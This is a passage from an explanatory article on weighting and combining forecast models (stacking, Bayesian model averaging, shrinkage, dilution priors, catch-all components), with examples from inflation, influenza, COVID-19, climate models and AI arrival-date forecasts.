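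Clarke warns that his examples are narrow. They mostly use independent predictors and similar amounts of variation in the data, the coefficients and the noise. He also scored coefficients rather than forecast distributions. His main finding still agrees with Yao and colleagues' simulations, and both suggest that stacking is the safer choice in an M-open problem with plenty of outcomes. Clarke suggests starting with stacking on a varied list of models, then narrowing the list and switching to BMA once a model seems close to the truth.

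Le and Clarke give a theoretical reason to trust stacking in large samples. They prove that the average held-out loss for any given set of weights converges to the loss a Bayesian would expect on the next observation. The weights that do best on held-out data are then also the best for prediction. The proof assumes independent observations and an M-complete problem. The result can't apply to M-open problems, which they define strictly as those where no true model is even conceivable, because there is no true distribution with which to define the expected loss.

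### Pseudo-BMA+

Stacking requires an optimisation, and Yao and colleagues offer a cheaper alternative. Pseudo-BMA keeps BMA's formula but replaces each marginal likelihood with the product of the model's leave-one-out densities:

w_k ∝ exp(Σ_i log p_k(y_i | y_−i)).

This removes most of the sensitivity to wide priors, because each model is fitted to the other observations before it predicts each one. But like BMA, it can give one model nearly all the weight because of a small lead that might be luck.

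Pseudo-BMA+ allows for luck with a method called the Bayesian bootstrap:

1. Give the n observations random shares that sum to one, with every set of shares equally likely.
2. Calculate each model's average leave-one-out log score using those shares, and multiply it by n.
3. Convert these totals into weights with the pseudo-BMA formula.
4. Repeat many times and average the weights.

The procedure is similar to Huggins and Miller's averaging over resampled data, but uses leave-one-out scores instead of marginal likelihoods.

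For the models that forecast 80% and 20%, pseudo-BMA is identical to BMA, because there are no parameters to fit. The other methods give different answers:

| Method | Weight on the 80% model after 6 of 10 | Forecast | Weight after 60 of 100 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMA and pseudo-BMA | 94% | 76% | nearly 100% | 80% |
| Pseudo-BMA+ | 73% | 64% | 98% | 79% |
| Stacking | 67% | 60% | 67% | 60% |

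Pseudo-BMA+ is close to stacking after ten trials but close to BMA after 100, because by then there is little doubt that the 80% model is the better of the two. Its weights reflect uncertainty about which model predicts best, which goes away with more data, and are not chosen to give the best combination. In Yao and colleagues' simulations, it did better than plain pseudo-BMA but usually not as well as stacking. They suggest using it when computation is demanding, or as a starting point for the stacking optimisation.

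### Too few observations

Stacking estimates its weights from data, and small samples make the estimates unstable. If the true chance of the event is 60%, the best weight on the 80% model is 2/3. But ten trials produce at least eight successes or at most two about 18% of the time, and stacking then puts all the weight on one model. With 100 trials this almost never happens. In the ten-trial table above, equal weights would have lost only 0.020 when the true chance was 60%, compared with 0.048 for stacking. Fixed weights don't depend on the sample, but equal weights would have lost 0.193 if the 80% model had been true.

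Models with many parameters add to the problem, because their leave-one-out scores are unreliable when data are scarce. Yao and colleagues found the scores poor with fewer than five observations per parameter. They suggest stabilising the weights with a prior, which could, for example, pull them towards equality. The choice of prior then affects the forecast, most of all when the data are least informative.

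### When the truth lies between the models

A mixture can be too wide even with the best possible weights. N(3.4, 1) lies between N(3, 1) and N(4, 1), but the best mixture of the eight candidates has a standard deviation of 1.11 instead of 1, because the gap between the two centres adds to its spread. This error is small, but it grows with the gap. Suppose the truth is N(0, 1) and the two candidates are N(−2, 1) and N(2, 1). The equal mixture has a standard deviation of 2.2, and its density at zero is about a seventh of the true density, which no other weights would improve.

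In this case, averaging quantiles with equal weights would give N(0, 1) exactly. Weights of 60% and 40% would turn N(3, 1) and N(4, 1) into N(3.4, 1). Quantile averaging suits models whose errors fall on either side of one answer, but not models with incompatible assumptions. With a long record of outcomes, one could compare the methods' held-out scores to see which works better.

Bayesian predictive synthesis makes the way of combining the models part of what the analyst estimates. Kenichiro McAlinn and Mike West developed a version for time series. It treats each model's forecast as information about the outcome, and the analyst specifies how the outcome depends on that information. If h_k is model k's forecast density and x_k is a value drawn from it, the combined forecast is

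p(y) = ∫ α(y | x₁, …, x_K) h₁(x₁) … h_K(x_K) dx₁ … dx_K.

The synthesis function α states the distribution of y given the models' values. If α picks one of the values, choosing x_k with probability w_k, the result is an ordinary mixture. If α instead sets

y = 0.6x₁ + 0.4x₂ + noise with a variance of 0.48,

where x₁ comes from N(3, 1) and x₂ from N(4, 1), the mean is 3.4 and the variance is 0.36 + 0.16 + 0.48 = 1. This reproduces N(3.4, 1) exactly. A constant added to the equation could also correct an error that all the models share, and the coefficients can change over time. But the analyst has to learn these extra quantities from past outcomes or supply them through priors, so synthesis needs at least as much evidence as stacking does.

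### Weights that change with circumstances

One model may be better in some circumstances and worse in others, and a single set of weights can't take advantage of this. Hierarchical stacking, which Yao and three co-authors introduced in 2022, lets the weights depend on conditions known at the time of the forecast. If x describes those conditions, the mixture becomes

p(y | x) = Σ_k w_k(x) p_k(y | x), with Σ_k w_k(x) = 1 for every x.

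Suppose the event happened in 40 of 50 weekday trials and 20 of 50 weekend trials, for the same total of 60 in 100. Stacking weekdays and weekends separately gives the 80% model a weight of one on weekdays and one third at weekends, so the combined forecasts are 80% and 40%. The average log score on these trials rises from −0.67 to −0.59.

Some of that gain would come from overfitting if there were only a few trials of each kind. The method is called hierarchical because it estimates all the weights together and pulls those for each condition towards a common pattern, which is called partial pooling. The weights for conditions with little data stay close to the pattern, while those for conditions with plenty of data can depart from it. Forecasters can therefore use finer categories, but they can't use the method to find which weights suit a condition unlike any in the data.

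### Stacking models written by a language model

The forecaster usually chooses the models, but a language model can also write them. Large Language Bayes, a system Justin Domke introduced in 2025, has a language model write many statistical models as short programs from a description of the problem in words. It fits each program to the data and combines the results with BMA. Nothing ensures that any of the programs is true, so the problem is M-open.

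In *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*, Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026) replaced BMA's weights with stacking weights. These weights maximise the leave-one-out log score minus a penalty for moving away from the BMA weights. They chose the strength of the penalty by testing several values on validation data. Some of the programs contain hidden variables that make the leave-one-out densities hard to calculate, so they used a lower bound on each density.

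The method was tested on three tasks: predicting the expected annual losses of US counties from hurricanes, from inland floods and from wildfires. For each task, Qwen2.5 Coder 32B, an open language model for programming, wrote 250 programs. Exact duplicates and programs that did not run were removed. The rest were fitted to 20 counties, and their forecasts were scored on another ten.

| Task | Largest BMA weight | Two largest stacking weights | BMA log score | Stacking log score |
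|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricanes | 100% | 76% and 24% | −5.983 | −5.999 |
| Inland floods | 100% | 59% and 41% | −370.340 | −370.340 |
| Wildfires | 99.8% | 67% and 33% | −177.922 | −177.897 |

BMA put essentially all its weight on one program every time, while stacking mainly used two. For hurricanes, stacking gave almost no weight to the program that BMA had chosen. The two methods' scores were nearly the same, and Bhide and colleagues accept that stacking did not improve the predictions. They argue that stacking is better because it represents the uncertainty about which model to use more faithfully.

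The results support that claim only weakly. For floods, the scores agree to three decimal places although stacking moved 41% of the weight to another program. The most likely explanation is that the two programs made almost the same forecasts for the ten counties, since removing exact duplicates leaves programs that differ only in wording or small details. Splitting weight between two such programs makes the weights look less certain but doesn't add uncertainty to the forecast.

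The flood score is also very poor. Even if −370 is a total for all ten counties, the forecasts gave the actual losses a typical density of about 10⁻¹⁶ per million dollars. At least some of the losses fell far outside the range the chosen programs allowed for, and neither set of weights corrected this. With only 20 counties to learn from, it is hard to tell whether a better combination was available among the other programs.

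## Do fitted weights forecast better than equal weights?

Stacking often beats BMA, but equal weights are harder to beat. In fields where new outcomes keep arriving, such as inflation and influenza, forecasters can test whether fitted weights do better.

Economists have often compared fitted and equal weights, mostly with single-number forecasts. Robert Clemen reviewed over two hundred articles in 1989 and concluded that researchers should use the simple average as a benchmark, according to *Bayesian forecast combination using time-varying features* (2021). In 2004 James Stock and Mark Watson found that the best weighting schemes often made little or no use of past data. They called this the forecast combination puzzle. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) quotes their definition: "the repeated finding that simple combination forecasts outperform sophisticated adaptive combination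 methods". This is puzzling because equal weights are among the options when fitting. Weights chosen for the best score on past data therefore can't score worse than equal weights on those data, yet they often do worse on new data.

### The cost of estimating a weight

The main explanation is that forecasters have to estimate the best weights, and the estimation error can reduce accuracy by more than the best weights would improve it. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* attributes this explanation to Smith and Wallis (2009), who showed that a simple average can forecast better than fitted weights when the best weights are close to equal.

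Suppose two forecasts have independent errors that average zero. The first has an error variance of 1 and the second 1.5. With a weight of w on the first, the combined forecast has an expected squared error of

w² + 1.5(1 − w)².

The error is lowest at w = 0.6, where it equals 0.600. Equal weights give 0.625, so knowing the best weight would reduce the error by only 4%.

Now suppose the forecaster estimates w from n past outcomes, by choosing the value that would have given the lowest squared error. Missing the best weight by m adds 2.5m² to the expected squared error, where 2.5 is the sum of the two variances. If the errors are normally distributed, the estimate is right on average and has a variance of 0.6/(2.5(n − 2)). The expected squared error with a fitted weight is therefore

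0.6 + 0.6/(n − 2).

After ten outcomes, the fitted weight has a standard deviation of 0.17, so a weight anywhere from 0.43 to 0.77 would not be unusual. The expected squared error is 0.675, higher than with equal weights. The table shows the same calculation for other values of the second forecast's error variance.

| Second forecast's error variance | Best weight on the first | Error with best weight | Error with equal weights | Fitted on 10 outcomes | Fitted on 50 outcomes | Outcomes needed for fitting to win |
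|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.563 | 0.510 | never wins |
| 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.625 | 0.675 | 0.613 | 27 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.800 | 1.250 | 0.900 | 0.817 | 4 |

The error added by fitting the weights rises quickly with the number of forecasts. For K forecasts with normal errors, fitting the weights to n outcomes multiplies the lowest achievable error by 1 + (K − 1)/(n − K) on average. With ten forecasts and 20 outcomes, that is an increase of 90%. Requiring every weight to be at least zero, as a mixture does, limits the increase.

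Elliott (2011), as described in *Forecast combinations*, calculated bounds on how much the best weights can improve on equal ones and found that the improvement is often too small to offset estimation error. For whole distributions, *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) gives conditions under which equal weights are exactly optimal, using a family of scores that includes the continuous ranked probability score. One condition is that all the forecasts perform equally well on average, which the paper describes as a plausible default when there is little evidence about which forecast is better.

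### Changing conditions and weak tests

Estimation error would eventually disappear under stable conditions, but conditions may change. In the last row of the table, the best weight on the first forecast is 0.8. If the two forecasts then swapped error variances, that weight would give an expected squared error of 0.8² × 4 + 0.2² × 1 = 2.6, about twice the 1.25 from equal weights. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* cites Hendry and Clements (2004), who showed that when all the models are wrong, such sudden changes can make estimated optimal weights do worse than a simple average.

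Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute the puzzle to how researchers usually produce combined forecasts. They show that this approach can give tests comparing the forecasts low power, meaning that the tests often miss real differences. More efficient estimation avoids the problem where it is feasible.

Small differences in accuracy are hard to detect. In the example with variances of 1 and 1.5, even a forecaster who knew the best weight would need about 390 new outcomes before the expected lead over equal weights reached two standard errors. Many reported ties between fitted and equal weights are therefore weak evidence that the two are equally good. But low power doesn't make equal weights a worse choice for someone with a short record, because estimating the weights adds forecast error whether or not a test detects it.

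### Inflation forecasts

Diebold, Shin and Zhang (2020), in *On the Aggregation of Probability Assessments*, found that fitted weights did better in forecasting whole distributions. They used the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which participants give probabilities for ranges of eurozone inflation over the coming year. They kept 18 forecasters who had rarely missed several surveys in a row and filled in the gaps. Each quarter, they fitted mixture weights to the previous 20 quarters using the log score. They evaluated the combined forecasts over 75 quarters, from 2001 to 2019.

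The fitted mixture had an average log score of −1.88, compared with −1.98 for the simple average and −2.02 for the best individual forecaster. This means it typically gave the range that occurred about 10% more probability than the simple average did. On average, it gave weight to only three or four forecasters.

Some of this gain may come from correcting the forecasters' overconfidence rather than from identifying the better ones. Diebold and colleagues added a fictitious 19th forecaster who always gave every range the same probability. The fitted mixtures could use this forecaster, but the simple average included only the other 18. This made it easier for the mixtures to move probability from the centre to the tails, as the best ones tended to do from the financial crisis of 2008 onward. The 75 outcomes are also far from independent, since successive one-year forecasts overlap by nine months.

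*Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (Johnson, Luciani and colleagues, 2026), a newer study of the same survey, found no advantage for a simpler kind of fitted weight, the inverse of each forecaster's recent mean squared error. The study used 16 forecasters and evaluated 57 quarters, after an initial training period ending in mid-2010. With these weights, the combined forecast's root mean squared error was 13% larger than with equal weights. Its total log score was 0.86 lower, or about 0.015 a quarter, which is close to a tie.

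Unlike stacking weights, these weights don't depend on how the mixture scores. Also, no forecaster on the panel answered every quarter, so the weights had to keep shifting among those who answered in a given quarter.

Johnson and colleagues' main proposal did much better. It is a version of Bayesian predictive synthesis that keeps estimating what absent forecasters would have predicted. Its typical error was 7–8% smaller than with equal weights, and its total log score was higher by 32 to 33. But it fell behind for a time in the middle of the period and gained most of its lead during the pandemic and the inflation surge that followed. Because synthesis does more than set mixture weights, its success is little evidence for or against fitting them.

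### Influenza in the United States

The FluSight Network, a group of four research teams, tested stacking before the outcomes were known, so the teams could not choose a method because it happened to win. They combined 21 models (Reich, McGowan and colleagues, 2019, *Accuracy of real-time multi-model ensemble forecasts for seasonal influenza in the U.S.*). For the whole country and ten regions, the models forecast the share of doctor's visits due to flu-like illness up to four weeks ahead, as well as when each season would start, when it would peak and how high the peak would be.

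The teams fitted and compared the weights using forecasts from seven past seasons. They tried several versions of stacking, from one weight per model to separate weights for every combination of model, target and region. The scores below come from leaving out one season at a time. Each score is the geometric mean of the probabilities given to outcomes close enough to count as accurate, so higher is better.

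| Weights vary by | Number of weights | Score in training |
|---|---|---|
| Model only | 21 | 0.400 |
| Model and type of target (weekly or seasonal) | 42 | 0.406 |
| Model and each of the seven targets | 147 | 0.404 |
| Model, target and region | 1,617 | 0.400 |

The most detailed version did no better than the simplest, a result that estimation error would produce. The teams chose the version with 42 weights before the 2017/18 season and kept its weights fixed throughout. This version scored 0.337. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had its own unweighted average of 28 models, which scored 0.321. Stacking thus gave about 5% more probability to the accurate values.

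The 5% margin reflects both the weighting and the choice of models, because over two-thirds of the models in the CDC's average were not in the network's set. Reich and colleagues also report that the weighted mixtures beat equal weights on the network's own 21 models, which is a cleaner comparison. The test covered only one season, and all its regions and targets depended on the same national epidemic, though that season was a demanding one, with one of the highest peaks in two decades. The CDC adopted the stacked forecast as its main one for the following year.

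The teams had a record of seven seasons, which is long for this field, and influenza returns every winter in a broadly similar form. Reich and colleagues point out that a new pandemic would offer no such history, but that forecasters could still use a simple average.

### COVID-19 cases and deaths

The pandemic soon provided that harder test. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub combined weekly forecasts from many teams, and the CDC based its official forecasts on the results. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2022) compared equal weights on all the models with a "trained" method, which each week selected the ten models with the best scores over the previous 12 weeks and gave the better ones more weight. Both methods took the median of the models' quantiles, so they differed only in which models they included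 and how much weight they gave each one.

Training improved forecasts of both cases and deaths in US states during development, which ended in April 2021. Ray and colleagues then stopped changing the methods and scored new forecasts from May 2021 to March 2022. Training still improved forecasts of deaths, but it made forecasts of cases worse. The trained method's average error score, measured in weekly cases, was about 2,400 higher than that of equal weights.

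The difference seems to come from how stable the models' skill was. A few models were consistently good at forecasting deaths, partly because deaths follow reported cases. The trained method gave those models more weight and beat equal weights in nearly every week. Cases had no comparable early signal, and a model could go from best to worst within weeks. In July 2021 only one model predicted rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave, and it earned the best score by a wide margin. The trained method gave that model more weight just as the wave began to fade, but the model kept predicting growth. The same thing happened with another model during the Omicron wave in January 2022.

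In Europe, the trained method forecast both cases and deaths worse than equal weights did. Ray and colleagues suspect that missing forecasts were part of the reason. About half of the European models covered only a few countries, so choosing the ten best models overall left only a few to combine in many countries.

### Lasting differences in skill

The evidence favours fitted weights when some models are consistently much worse than others. Dormann, Calabrese and colleagues reach a similar view for their own field in *Model averaging in ecology*. They warn that fitted weights may do no better than equal ones, and that an average using them can even be worse than a single model. But they consider removing poor models a substantial benefit, and note that simulations favouring equal weights tend to include only reasonably good models. They believe fitted weights help beyond removing poor models,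 but say researchers still need to show this.

A review of 180 studies found that averaging usually reduced prediction error compared with the individual models, but this doesn't settle how to set the weights.

Simulations by Diebold and colleagues show how much the benefit of fitted weights depends on differences in skill between forecasters. Twenty forecasters each receive a noisy signal about the quantity to be forecast, and the analyst has 20 past outcomes for setting the weights. All the signals are equally noisy in one version, while in the other, half the forecasters receive signals with five times as much noise as the rest. The table gives average log scores over 10,000 repetitions.

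| Method | All equally skilled | Half much less skilled |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | −1.15 | −1.64 |
| Fitted weights | −1.31 | −1.29 |
| Equal weights on the ten with the best joint record | −1.18 | −1.18 |
| Fitted weights, shrunk towards equality | −1.15 | −1.19 |

Fitted weights do 0.16 worse than equal weights when the forecasters don't differ, and 0.35 better when they differ a lot. Averaging a good subset equally does well in both cases, which suggests that most of the gain comes from leaving out bad forecasters. The inflation data support this: an equal average of the four forecasters with the best joint record scored −1.87, about the same as fitted weights. The results in the last two rows of the table are somewhat optimistic, because an analyst wouldn't know in advance that ten was a good number or how much to shrink.

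Fitted weights can also reliably identify a poor model while varying widely among the good ones. *A stacked ensemble method for forecasting influenza-like illness visit volumes* combined four models of visits to emergency departments over seven flu seasons. For forecasts one week ahead, the weight on one model ranged from 0.14 to 0.54 and the weight on another from 0.15 to 0.64. A third model never received more than 0.08. The variation could come from real changes in skill or from estimation error, and it's impossible to tell which from the weights alone.

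With a long enough record and stable conditions, fitted weights should forecast at least as well as equal weights. Le and Clarke (2022), in *Model Averaging Is Asymptotically Better Than Model Selection For Prediction*, prove that, under certain conditions, several kinds of model average, including stacking, eventually predict at least as well as any of their components. Equal weights are also among the weights that stacking can produce, so with unlimited data stacking should do at least as well as they do. But it is hard to know whether a particular record is long enough, and for an arrival date there is no record to fit the weights to.

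### Shrinking fitted weights towards equality

A forecaster doesn't have to choose between the two extremes. Shrinkage starts from fitted weights and pulls them part of the way back towards equality. In the two-forecast example with variances of 1 and 1.5, the best share of the distance to move from equality towards the fitted weight is

g²/(g² + v),

where g is the gap between the best weight and one half, and v is the variance of the fitted weight. After ten outcomes, g is 0.1 and v is 0.03, so the forecaster should move only a quarter of the way. A fitted weight of 0.8 would become 0.575. The expected squared error is then 0.619, slightly better than the 0.625 from equal weights and much better than the 0.675 from full fitting. After 50 outcomes, the best share rises to two-thirds.

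For mixtures of K models, Diebold and colleagues build the pull into the fitting. One version chooses the weights that maximise

Σ_t log Σ_k w_k p_k(y_t) − λ Σ_k (w_k − 1/K)²,

where p_k(y_t) is the probability that model k gave to outcome t. The first term is the mixture's total log score and the second is a penalty for unequal weights. With λ = 0 there is no shrinkage, and a very large λ forces the weights to be equal.

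Another version subtracts a different penalty, −λ Σ log w_k, from the log score. This penalty grows without limit as any weight approaches zero, so every model keeps some weight. It is equivalent to a Bayesian prior that favours equal weights.

Take the two models that always give an event an 80% or a 20% chance, and suppose the event happens in 80% of trials. The second kind of penalty gives the first model these weights:

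| Strength of penalty (λ) | After 8 of 10 | After 80 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 79% | 93% |
| 10 | 58% | 79% |

A fixed penalty shrinks the weights toward equality less as outcomes accumulate, which is desirable if conditions are stable. If the models' skill keeps changing, old outcomes are less informative and the weights should stay closer to equal.

The strength of the penalty, λ, is hard to choose. In the inflation study, shrinkage improved the fitted mixture's score only from −1.88 to −1.86, even though Diebold and colleagues chose λ after seeing the outcomes. A forecaster working in real time would have to estimate λ from the same short record as the weights, or set it by judgement.

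A simpler safeguard is to cap the weight of any one model. Ray and colleagues tried this on past COVID-19 forecasts after seeing how the trained method had failed. Caps of 0.2 or 0.3 greatly improved the case forecasts, mostly near the peaks of waves. For deaths, a cap of 0.3 or more made little difference, because the method had rarely given one model that much weight. A cap of 0.1, which forces equal weights on the ten selected models, improved neither set of forecasts. The Hub adopted a cap of 0.3 in January 2022.

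## What if the models copy one another or all leave something out?

An equal mixture of Models A and B gives each forecast half the weight. Suppose someone publishes a second version of Model A with the same forecast, and the forecaster still weights every model equally. The copy adds no evidence about AI, but A's forecast now gets two thirds of the weight, and the merged median moves from 2040 to about 2035. A copy of Model B would also add no evidence, but would have moved the median to 2053.

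### Copies under BMA and stacking

BMA has the same weakness if all models start with equal prior probabilities. Adding a copy doubles the prior odds of the duplicated model, and the data can't undo this because both copies fit them equally well.

Yao and colleagues tested the effect of copies using their eight normal candidates for data from N(3.4, 1). They kept the sample size at 15 and added more and more copies of N(4, 1). In a sample whose mean is exactly 3.4, BMA gives N(4, 1) 18% of the weight if it appears once, 31% if twice and 69% if ten times. The best mixture gives it about 38%, so in this sample the first copies happen to help and later ones push its weight too high. Averaged over 500 simulated samples, BMA's log score got worse as they added copies.

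Stacking's score didn't change, apart from numerical noise. Any mixture that uses a copy can also be made without it, so the best achievable score stays the same. The data determine the total weight on the identical models but not how to divide it among them. Stacking handles copies less well if the forecaster shrinks the weights towards equality, as is sensible with a short record. Pulling each of K weights towards 1/K pulls the combined weight of a model and its copy towards 2/K.

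A long list of similar models doesn't help stacking either. Yao notes that the benefit of stacking depends only on the range of mixtures the models can form, and advises against including many weak models.

### Dilution priors

A Bayesian can use the prior to correct for models that copy one another. A dilution prior gives each cluster of similar models a reasonable share of the probability, then divides that share among its members (*The Median Probability Model and Correlated Variables*, 2018).

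George (2010), in *Dilution Priors*, shows what can happen without a dilution prior. Suppose a regression has one distinctive predictor and ten nearly identical ones. There are 2¹¹ = 2,048 subsets of predictors but only four substantially different models: neither kind of predictor, the distinctive one alone, the near-identical ones alone, or both kinds. Equal probabilities on the subsets give the model with the distinctive predictor alone a prior probability of 1 in 2,048, while a dilution prior gives it 1 in 4.

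For models that aren't regressions, George describes a rule that makes each model's prior probability proportional to the sum of its distances from the others. Three equally distant models get a third each. If two of them become identical, they get a quarter each and the third model gets half.

The rule only partly corrects for duplication when there are more than two distinct views. If one of three equally distant models is copied, the duplicated view gets 40% of the weight, compared with 50% under equal weights and 33% before the copy was added. George also warns against using dilution priors to compare two models, since their relative strength shouldn't depend on whether a third is on the list.

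The correction may matter more for interpreting the weights than for forecasting. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* cites a comparison by Moser and Hofmarcher (2014) in which a uniform prior and a dilution prior predicted about equally well but led to very different conclusions about which predictors belonged in the model.

For AI forecasts, the difficult step is deciding what counts as a cluster. Equal weights on Cotra's six anchors would give half the total to her three neural-network anchors, which differ only in horizon length. Counting the three as one approach out of four would give them a quarter. Cotra gave them 65%, which is defensible because she judged the probability of each range directly instead of counting anchors.

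### Climate models that share code

Climate scientists have studied this problem more than most. The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) collects simulations from research groups around the world, and the groups often share ideas, code and whole model components. Many studies weight the models equally, a practice known as "model democracy". *ClimateBench v2.0* (2026) says this practice persists despite growing evidence that it is suboptimal.

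The simplest correction is to count each model once, however many simulations it contributes. Jiang, Shi and Raftery (2026), in *Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models*, grouped 51 simulations into 37 models by name before applying BMA. This avoids counting repeated runs of the same model separately, but closely related models can still be counted more than once, as with the high- and low-resolution versions of the German model MPI-ESM1-2.

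Brunner, Pendergrass and colleagues (2020), in *Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models by performance*, measured similarity from the models' output instead. Before rescaling, the weight of model i is

w_i = exp(−(D_i/σ_D)²) / [1 + Σ_{j≠i} exp(−(S_ij/σ_S)²)].

D_i is model i's distance from past observations, including the warming trend and the year-to-year variability of temperature. S_ij is its distance from model j, based on maps of average temperature and air pressure. The constants σ_D and σ_S set how quickly the weight changes with each distance. If model j is an exact copy of model i, S_ij = 0 and the copy adds 1 to the denominator, which halves model i's weight if it has no other relatives. A model at distance σ_S adds 0.37.

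Brunner and colleagues tested the denominator by removing one simulation from a model and entering it as a new model. The weight of MIROC6, which has no close relatives, fell by almost half. The weight of MPI-ESM1-2-HR fell by only about 20%, which is roughly what the formula implies if existing relatives had already raised its denominator to about 4. Most of the other models that lost weight share components with MPI-ESM1-2-HR, but one of them, MRI-ESM2-0, has no obvious connection to it.

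When applied to 33 models under a high-emissions scenario, the full weights lowered the average projected warming by the end of the century from 4.1°C to 3.7°C and narrowed the likely range by 13%. The numerator lowered the average because several models that project strong warming matched past observations poorly.

Brunner and colleagues checked the method by treating each of 27 older models in turn as the real climate. Weighting improved the forecasts by about 17% on average but made them worse in about 15% of cases. The weights reflect both performance and independence, so the test doesn't show how much the correction for copies contributed. It also can't detect an error that both generations of models share.

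Annan and Hargreaves (2017), in *On the meaning of independence in climate science*, object to using similarity of output as a measure of dependence. Two models may agree because both are accurate, and weights that penalise similarity would then favour worse models. There is also no natural distance between outputs beyond which models count as independent. For example, the similarity between MRI-ESM2-0 and the German model could reflect hidden borrowing or two teams getting the same things right. Some researchers instead give more weight to models near the average, treating similarity as a sign of reliability.

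The objection is weaker for Brunner and colleagues' weights, because the numerator separately rewards accuracy. But the denominator still lowers both models' weights when two teams reach the same good answer by different methods. Where the history of the models is known, as it usually is for AI forecasts, checking what each team borrowed seems a better way to judge independence than comparing outputs.

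### Agreement among models with shared inputs

When several models give similar dates, it is tempting to become more confident. Suppose K forecasts each have an error with standard deviation σ, and any two errors have correlation ρ. The variance of their average error is

σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/K].

If σ = 4 years and the three forecasts are independent, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 2.3 years. If ρ = 0.8 instead, it is 3.7 years, and adding more forecasts with the same correlation could not bring it below 3.6.

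Climate research shows that assuming models are independent can be misleading. Annan and Hargreaves consider estimates of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. If the errors of 19 models in an earlier round of CMIP were independent and centred on zero, the true value would be 3.2°C, give or take 0.3°C, with 95% confidence. Even with only eight such models, the chance that all would fall on the same side of the truth is 1 in 128, so their range would almost certainly contain it. Annan and Hargreaves don't believe such precision, because the models' errors are visibly correlated and their average stays biased as more models are added. Pirtle (2010) concludes more generally that agreement between models doesn't confirm a result unless the models are independent.

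Annan and Hargreaves propose a test from probability theory. Two models are not independent if one model's forecast would still help you predict the other's once you knew the true answer.

Cotra's anchors fail the test because they share one forecast of affordable compute. Someone who knew the true date and learned that the medium-horizon anchor was too early would expect the long-horizon anchor to be too early as well. If developers can afford only a tenth as much compute each year as that forecast says, then in the rough calculation given earlier, the lifetime anchor's date becomes about two and a half years later, and the medium- and long-horizon dates about four years later. The anchors still differ from one another about as much as before, so their spread doesn't reveal the error. Mixing them is still legitimate, but the forecaster has to add uncertainty about compute separately, because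 no collection of anchors can supply it.

The AI Futures Project's three methods for dating an automated coder aren't independent either, since they run inside one larger model. Halstead notes that the model's input series hadn't been updated since December, and he now expects more spending on AI. Updating the inputs would probably make all three dates earlier.

Kokotajlo cites another agreement between forecasts. He compares actual progress with *AI 2027*, the group's earlier scenario, and finds it is running at about 75% of the scenario's speed. This implies an automated coder in mid-2027, or early 2028 if the speed is 60%. The comparison doesn't depend on the larger model in the same way, so it adds some evidence. But it relies partly on the group's own estimates of how much AI speeds up AI software research and development, and largely the same people wrote the scenario and chose the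 model's inputs.

A forecaster can check whether the methods share an input by changing it and rerunning each one. If all the dates move together, their agreement is not evidence that the input is right. A method that doesn't use that input would provide stronger support.

### A catch-all for what every model omits

Correcting for copies only redistributes weight among the listed models. To allow for the possibility that all of them are wrong, a forecaster can add a catch-all component, a deliberately broad distribution for that case. If the models' mixture gives arrival by year y a probability of F(y), the catch-all gives G(y), and its weight is c, the result is

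(1 − c)F(y) + cG(y).

Cotra's remaining 10%, for example, is a catch-all in which TAI doesn't arrive this century.

The shape of G should reflect how the models could fail. An unexpected algorithm would bring the date forward, while a missing ingredient such as suitable data would delay it, perhaps forever. Forecasters often think only of delays. Halstead lists unknown factors as a reason for later dates, but he also names omissions that suggest earlier ones, including signs that AI already matches human experts' judgement about which research to pursue. A catch-all that covers only delays is therefore a substantive claim about AI that needs its own argument.

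One way to choose c is to look at how often similar models have missed. Suppose their 90% intervals missed 20% of past outcomes, twice as many as they should have. If the catch-all's outcomes always fall outside those intervals, then

0.1(1 − c) + c = 0.2,

which gives c = 11%. If they fall outside only half the time, c has to be 25%. The weight and the shape therefore have to be chosen together.

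Without such a record, the forecaster has to judge how thoroughly people have tested the models. Lifland does this informally. The group's previous model gave a median of December 2028 for a superhuman coder, a milestone slightly beyond the automated coder, and he moved his own forecast to 2030 to allow for unknown mistakes. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate. He makes a smaller allowance for the current model because the group has tested it better. His final forecast already includes this allowance, so anyone who mixes it with others should reduce c accordingly.

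Data can't set the weight of a catch-all labelled only "something else", because both BMA and stacking need predictions from every component and this one makes none. Suppose the catch-all starts with a weight of 10% and the listed models together gave the data a probability of 2%. The catch-all's weight would fall to about 1% if it had given the data a probability of 0.2%, but rise to 53% if it had given a probability of 20%, and the label provides no basis for choosing between those figures.

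A forecaster can estimate the catch-all's weight from data if the catch-all has a forecast of its own. The fictitious forecaster in Diebold and colleagues' inflation study, who always gave every range the same probability, worked this way. But the weight measures how useful that flat forecast was on past outcomes, so it may be a poor guide to an obstacle that has never appeared.

### What a 10% catch-all does to the dates

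If 10% of the weight goes to "never", the equal mixture of Models A and B keeps the other 90%. The combined probability then reaches 50% when the mixture alone reaches 0.5/0.9 = 55.6%, which happens in 2048, eight years after the original median. The original 90% date was 2068, but the combined probability now never reaches 90%, because the mixture alone would have to reach 100%.

Other shapes with the same weight have quite different effects:

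| What the 10% catch-all assumes | Median | 90% date |
|---|---|---|
| No catch-all | 2040 | 2068 |
| Arrival between 2026 and 2030, all dates equally likely | 2037 | 2068 |
| Arrival between 2026 and 2126, all dates equally likely | 2045 | 2073 |
| Never | 2048 | none |

The median moves so far because it lies in the gap between the two models' forecasts, where the mixture gains less than one percentage point of probability a year. With Model A alone, a 10% chance of "never" would delay the median by about seven months. The 90% date would still disappear, because it cannot exist when the chance of "never" is 10% or more, whatever the models forecast.

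## What can set the weights when the event happens only once?

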